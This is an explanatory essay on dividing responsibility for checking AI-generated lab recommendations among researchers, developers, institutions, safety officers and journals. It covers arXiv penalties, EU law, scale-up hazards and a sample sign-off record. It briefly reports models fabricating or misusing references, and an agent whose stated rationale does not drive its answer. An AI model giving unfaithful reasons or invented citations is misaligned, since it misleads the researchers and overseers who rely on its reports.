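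The preprint server arXiv has the most concrete penalty. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told the CERN Courier (2026) that authors risk a year's suspension if there is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that don't exist. Some authors then have to submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers, before arXiv lifts the remaining restrictions. Research-integrity experts welcomed the penalty but doubted arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

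It is also easier to prove that a reference was fabricated than that it was misused. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, notes that models still cite real papers for claims those papers don't support. A chemist who misused the morpholine procedure by citing it as evidence of what the base does would probably not be suspended.

These rules all focus on papers and grant applications, but a wrong rationale can cause harm in the laboratory months before anyone writes a paper. The rules hold researchers responsible for the output but don't specify how thoroughly they must check it. They also don't assign anyone to test whether the stated reasons drove the recommendation, to measure the system's error rate on the group's own chemistry, or to stop a reaction. They give almost no role to the technician, who may never become an author.

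### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act leaves most of these gaps open. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), legislators amended the act in 2026, and it applies only in part until 2028. The act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A model that a university trains for its own use in choosing bases could qualify. A commercial chatbot doesn't qualify merely because a chemist uses it, since its developer sells it for many other purposes. Even exempt research must follow recognised ethical and professional standards, according to a recital reproduced by the AI Act Explorer. The exemption's boundary is unclear, and stakeholders have asked for guidance on it, particularly for pre-clinical research, according to Interoperable Europe.

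Even if the act applied, it would do little for the chemist. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and choosing a base for an amide isn't among the uses it lists as high-risk. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have further duties, which a voluntary code of practice explains, but these concern systemic risks such as help with chemical weapons.

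The code is still a useful model for a laboratory. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The developer must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The integrity rules make researchers responsible for AI output without similarly guaranteeing them time or access.

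Laboratory safety law puts the main duty on the employer. Under the EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work, employers must protect workers in every aspect of their work, and workers' own duties don't reduce that responsibility. A 1998 directive on chemical agents adds that new work with hazardous chemicals may begin only after the employer has assessed the risk and taken the necessary precautions. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's laboratory standard requires a written chemical hygiene plan that names a responsible officer and lists the operations that need approval in advance. A laboratory could add to that list any AI-recommended procedure run at a new scale.

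An employer therefore can't replace the risk assessment with a model's assurance that a procedure is safe. But these laws protect people from injury, so a safe reaction with a false rationale doesn't break them. Depending on the country, they may not cover students who aren't employees, so a university should give those students the same protection.

### Two views of responsibility

Many editors and publishers hold the user-responsibility view, that whoever uses a model's output is responsible for all of it. The model can't be disciplined or asked to make amends, whereas the user chose to act on its advice and could have refused. Making one person responsible also prevents the developer, the university and the researcher from blaming one another. And researchers have a stronger reason to check carefully if they know nobody else will take the blame.

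On the shared-duty view, suppliers and institutions must do part of the checking. Users of closed models often can't edit the reasoning trace, so they can't run some of the tests of whether the stated reasons affected the recommendation. They also lack time. If a full set of checks takes six hours and a group receives 20 recommendations a week, that is 120 hours of checking, or three people's working weeks. If users are required to do all of this, most will sign off without doing the checks.

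Sharing the work can also save a lot of time. Suppose a model tends to misread one kind of acyl chloride. If 300 laboratories each spend two hours discovering this, they spend 600 hours, while the developer might find it in 40 hours and correct it for everyone. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a fault that affects every user, that will often be the developer.

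Researchers who can't check a recommendation for a dangerous procedure shouldn't use it. A defender of user responsibility could apply the same rule to every recommendation, but that is too strict for routine work. Chemists don't analyse every bottle of benzoyl chloride before they use it. The supplier tests each batch and issues a certificate, and the chemist checks the label, looks for signs of damp and runs a control. The chemist is still responsible for the experiment, and the supplier for the certificate.

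John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) defends such reliance more generally. On his account, a chemist can rationally accept a toxicologist's claim if she has good reasons to believe that the toxicologist has good reasons for it, even if she doesn't have the evidence and couldn't understand it. His main example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. If science depends on this kind of trust, we can't reasonably require each researcher to verify everything personally.

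Hardwig's argument gives less support for trusting a model's rationale. The chemist needs reasons to believe that the toxicologist has evidence, and can usually find some in the toxicologist's training, reputation and answers to questions. A model's record on similar reactions can justify some trust in its recommendations. But as Zhang and Li found with their edited data files, an agent can give the right answer without relying on the evidence. So someone must have tested the system on the type of claim in question, and the researcher needs to know who tested it and what they found.

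In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can protect an automated system by absorbing the blame for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many accounts blamed the operators, but a control-room light had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open. The light showed only that the command to close the valve had been sent.

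A researcher usually has more control than an operator in an emergency. A chemist can reject the recommendation, wait for advice or try the reaction on a small scale, so it is fair to blame one who skipped a ten-minute check. Elish's argument applies better when the researcher could not have found the fault, for instance because the developer changed the model without telling anyone. It also applies when a supervisor expects results from 20 recommendations a week and allows no time to check them. In both cases it is unfair to blame the researcher, but that doesn't establish who should have done the check.

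The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate the decision to act from the checks behind it. The person who runs the reaction should answer for that decision, including whether the necessary checks were done, and whoever signs a check should answer for that check. If the developer publishes a false error rate and the chemist had no reason to doubt it, the developer is at fault for the error. The chemist would still be at fault for using that rate to justify a kind of reaction the developer never tested.

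### Four criteria for dividing the work

Four questions can decide who should do each check:

1. Access: who can see or change what the check requires?
2. Competence: who would recognise the fault?
3. Authority to stop: whose objection would prevent the next step?
4. Cost of error: who would suffer if the check failed, and who gains time or money by skipping it?

The people who do the checking should have the necessary access and competence. Whoever gives final approval needs authority, because an objection is of little use if the group can ignore it. The more harm an error would do, the more independent the check should be. If a mistake would injure a technician and skipping the check would save the supervisor a week, the supervisor shouldn't be the only person who can approve the run.

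The criteria can conflict. For example, the developer has the best access to the model but also profits from a good result. The institution should therefore repeat a sample of the developer's tests, using methods that need only ordinary prompts, such as planted hints. A student may be the first to notice a fault but have little power to object. A simple remedy is to let anyone involved stop a run, and to require the safety officer to answer in writing before it resumes.

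| Check | Who does it | Main reason | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model's stated reasons affect its answers | Developer | Has access to the traces and the model | The institution repeats a sample with its own prompts |
| The system's error rate on local chemistry or protocols | Institution | Can test once for many groups | It tests again when the model version changes |
| Structures, quantities and by-products | Requesting researcher | Knows what will go into the flask | The institution supplies the checking programs |
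| Whether cited passages support the claims | Requesting researcher | Has the sources and knows the intended use | A colleague rereads a sample |
| Whether the conclusion follows the data | Requesting researcher | Has the original file | A colleague prepares the reversed copy and keeps the key |
| Whether a better alternative exists | Independent expert | Has the practical experience | The expert ranks the options before seeing the model's choice |
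| Heat, toxicity, pressure and waste | Safety officer | Can stop the work | The person running the reaction can stop it too |
| Whether an experiment could refute the reason | Requesting researcher | Can run the experiment | An independent expert agrees the thresholds beforehand |
| References and disclosure in the paper | Journal | Can refuse publication | Authors keep the records in case editors ask |

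The journal's check comes too late to prevent an accident, so the laboratory should not rely on it for safety. A small group without an independent expert can ask another department or pay a consultant. If neither is possible, it should limit itself to work where a mistake would be harmless.

If the developer refuses to share its test results, a researcher who can't run the tests isn't responsible for them. The record should show that nobody has established what drove the recommendation. The group can still go ahead with a routine reaction based on the other checks. For dangerous work, the institution can refuse to buy the system unless the developer shares the results.

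### Scaling the checks

A group can estimate whether a check is worth its time:

benefit = *p* · *d* · *L* − *C*

where *p* is the probability of a fault, *d* is the chance that the check catches it, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *C* is the cost of the check. Suppose 5% of recommendations contain a serious fault, a reviewer catches 60% of them, and a failed reaction costs eight hours. The review saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 8 = 0.24 hours on average, or about 14 minutes. That justifies running a program and reading a cited passage, but not an hour of a specialist's time. If a failure would cost 400 hours, the same review saves 12 hours.

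This calculation works for lost time and materials. It shouldn't be used to justify a small chance of serious injury to save a technician an afternoon, and an employer couldn't legally skip a required assessment on those grounds. The minimum level of checking therefore depends on hazard and reversibility. An irreversible step needs more scrutiny even when nobody could be hurt, such as using the last five milligrams of a natural product.

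The hazard of the triethylamine recommendation can change with scale even when the rationale stays the same. Suppose the reaction releases 150 kilojoules per mole. At one millimole, it releases 150 joules, which an ice bath easily absorbs. If the group instead makes ten moles in 20 litres of dichloromethane, each litre receives 75 kilojoules and warms by about one degree for every 1.6 kilojoules. If everything reacted at once and no heat escaped, the mixture would warm by about 47 °C, enough to take it from 0 °C past the solvent's boiling point of 40 °C.

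A large vessel is also harder to cool. A vessel holding 20 litres has about one-thirteenth as much surface per litre as one of the same shape holding 10 millilitres. Slow addition would keep the temperature down, but the rationale about HCl doesn't mention heat, so a reviewer who checked only its claims would miss the problem.

In an animal study, a mistake can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose a protocol gives a dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram, and a model misreads it as 10 milligrams per mouse. A 25-gram mouse would get 10 milligrams instead of 0.25, which is 40 times the intended dose. In the EU, a public authority must authorise such a project before it starts, along with any later changes that could harm the animals' welfare. A researcher therefore can't adopt a model's new dose halfway through the study just because the model's rationale has passed the group's own checks.

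| | Routine reaction, 1 mmol | Scale-up, 10 mol | Animal study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely cost of a serious mistake | A lost day | Burns, solvent exposure, a lost batch | Suffering, deaths, unusable data |
| Can the group undo it? | Yes, by repeating the reaction | Only the loss of material | No |
| Minimum checks | Facts and key sources; existing risk assessment covers the run | Also heat measurements, an intermediate-scale run and an expert in large-scale chemistry | Also dose calculations by two people, a veterinarian and a statistician |
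| Approval before work starts | Requesting researcher, within limits set by the safety officer | Safety officer | The public authority, after the institution's own review |

A group should use the procedure and its scale to decide on the category before reading the rationale, because a confident rationale may make the work seem more routine than it is.

### A sign-off record

The following record covers the benzylamine reaction at one millimole. The people and test results in it are invented. The recommendation is 141 mg of benzoyl chloride, 107 mg of benzylamine and 121 mg of triethylamine in 10 mL of dichloromethane, with the benzoyl chloride added slowly at 0 °C.

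| Question | Signed by | What the signer did | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the system suitable for this use? | A. Moreau, for the institution | Tested this model version on 50 known amide reactions | Named the wrong by-product in 3; approved for small-scale use |
| Are the facts right? | L. Okafor, requesting researcher | Ran the atom balance and recalculated the amounts | HCl confirmed; 1.2 equivalents of base is enough |
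| Do the sources support the claims? | L. Okafor | Read the morpholine procedure and the textbook section | The procedure supports the conditions; the textbook supports the need for a base |
| Did the stated reason drive the choice? | Nobody | Not tested; the developer supplied no results | Unknown |
| Is triethylamine the best base? | Nobody | No expert review required at this scale | Unknown; DIPEA is a reasonable alternative |
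| Is the work safe? | R. Lindqvist, safety officer | Assessed acyl chloride reactions up to 5 mmol in a fume hood | Approved; stop adding if the mixture passes 10 °C |
| Should we run it? | L. Okafor | Confirmed that the run is within the approved limits | Yes, once |

*Valid until:* the substrate, base, solvent, scale or model version changes.

The two unsigned rows are as important as the signed ones. Someone who later wants to use triethylamine for 200 amides can see from the record that nobody has compared it with DIPEA or tested why the model chose it. A single box marked "approved" would hide this. The last line excludes the ten-mole reaction and the fragile isoxazole compound from the approval.

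One assessment covers all small reactions within the stated limits, so the safety officer doesn't have to sign for each one and can spend the time on cases that need individual judgement. If the group saves the prompts and answers with the record, it also gives an author most of what Elsevier asks for in the Methods section.

### When a second signature makes checking worse

Adding a second signature makes a procedure safer if both people check as carefully as they would alone. If each catches 60% of errors and their mistakes are independent, they both miss an error 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, compared with 40% for a single reviewer.

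But the researcher may skim because an expert will look later, while the expert assumes that the researcher has already checked the details. If each now catches only 30%, they both miss 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of errors, which is worse than one careful reviewer. In general, two signatures are worse than one when

*q*′ < 1 − √(1 − *q*)

where *q* is the share of errors that one person catches alone and *q*′ is the share that each catches when there are two. If *q* is 60%, the threshold is about 37%. Even two careful reviewers may add little if both read the same model-written summary, since an error in the summary can mislead both of them.

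Hospitals have long used double-checks when giving medicines. *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (Koyama et al., 2020), a review of the research, found too little evidence to conclude that they reduce errors more than single checks. This suggests that a laboratory shouldn't assume a second check of a rationale will help, although the review doesn't show that double-checks are useless, and checking a dose at the bedside differs from reviewing a rationale.

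Joint authorship creates the same risk, because each author may assume that another has checked the references. Sigurðsson told the CERN Courier that arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible for a paper's content, which gives everyone a reason to check. If a collaboration of thousands submitted an offending paper, arXiv wouldn't suspend everyone and would rely on the collaboration to identify the member responsible. A smaller group can name someone to check the references before it submits the paper, so that it doesn't have to work out afterwards who was responsible.

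In the laboratory, each person who signs should check something different, as in the record above. If a hazard is serious enough for two people to check the same thing, each should work alone from the original sources and write down their findings before comparing them. For the mouse dose, both would start from the animal's weight and the approved protocol, and neither would see the other's number or the model's until both had finished.
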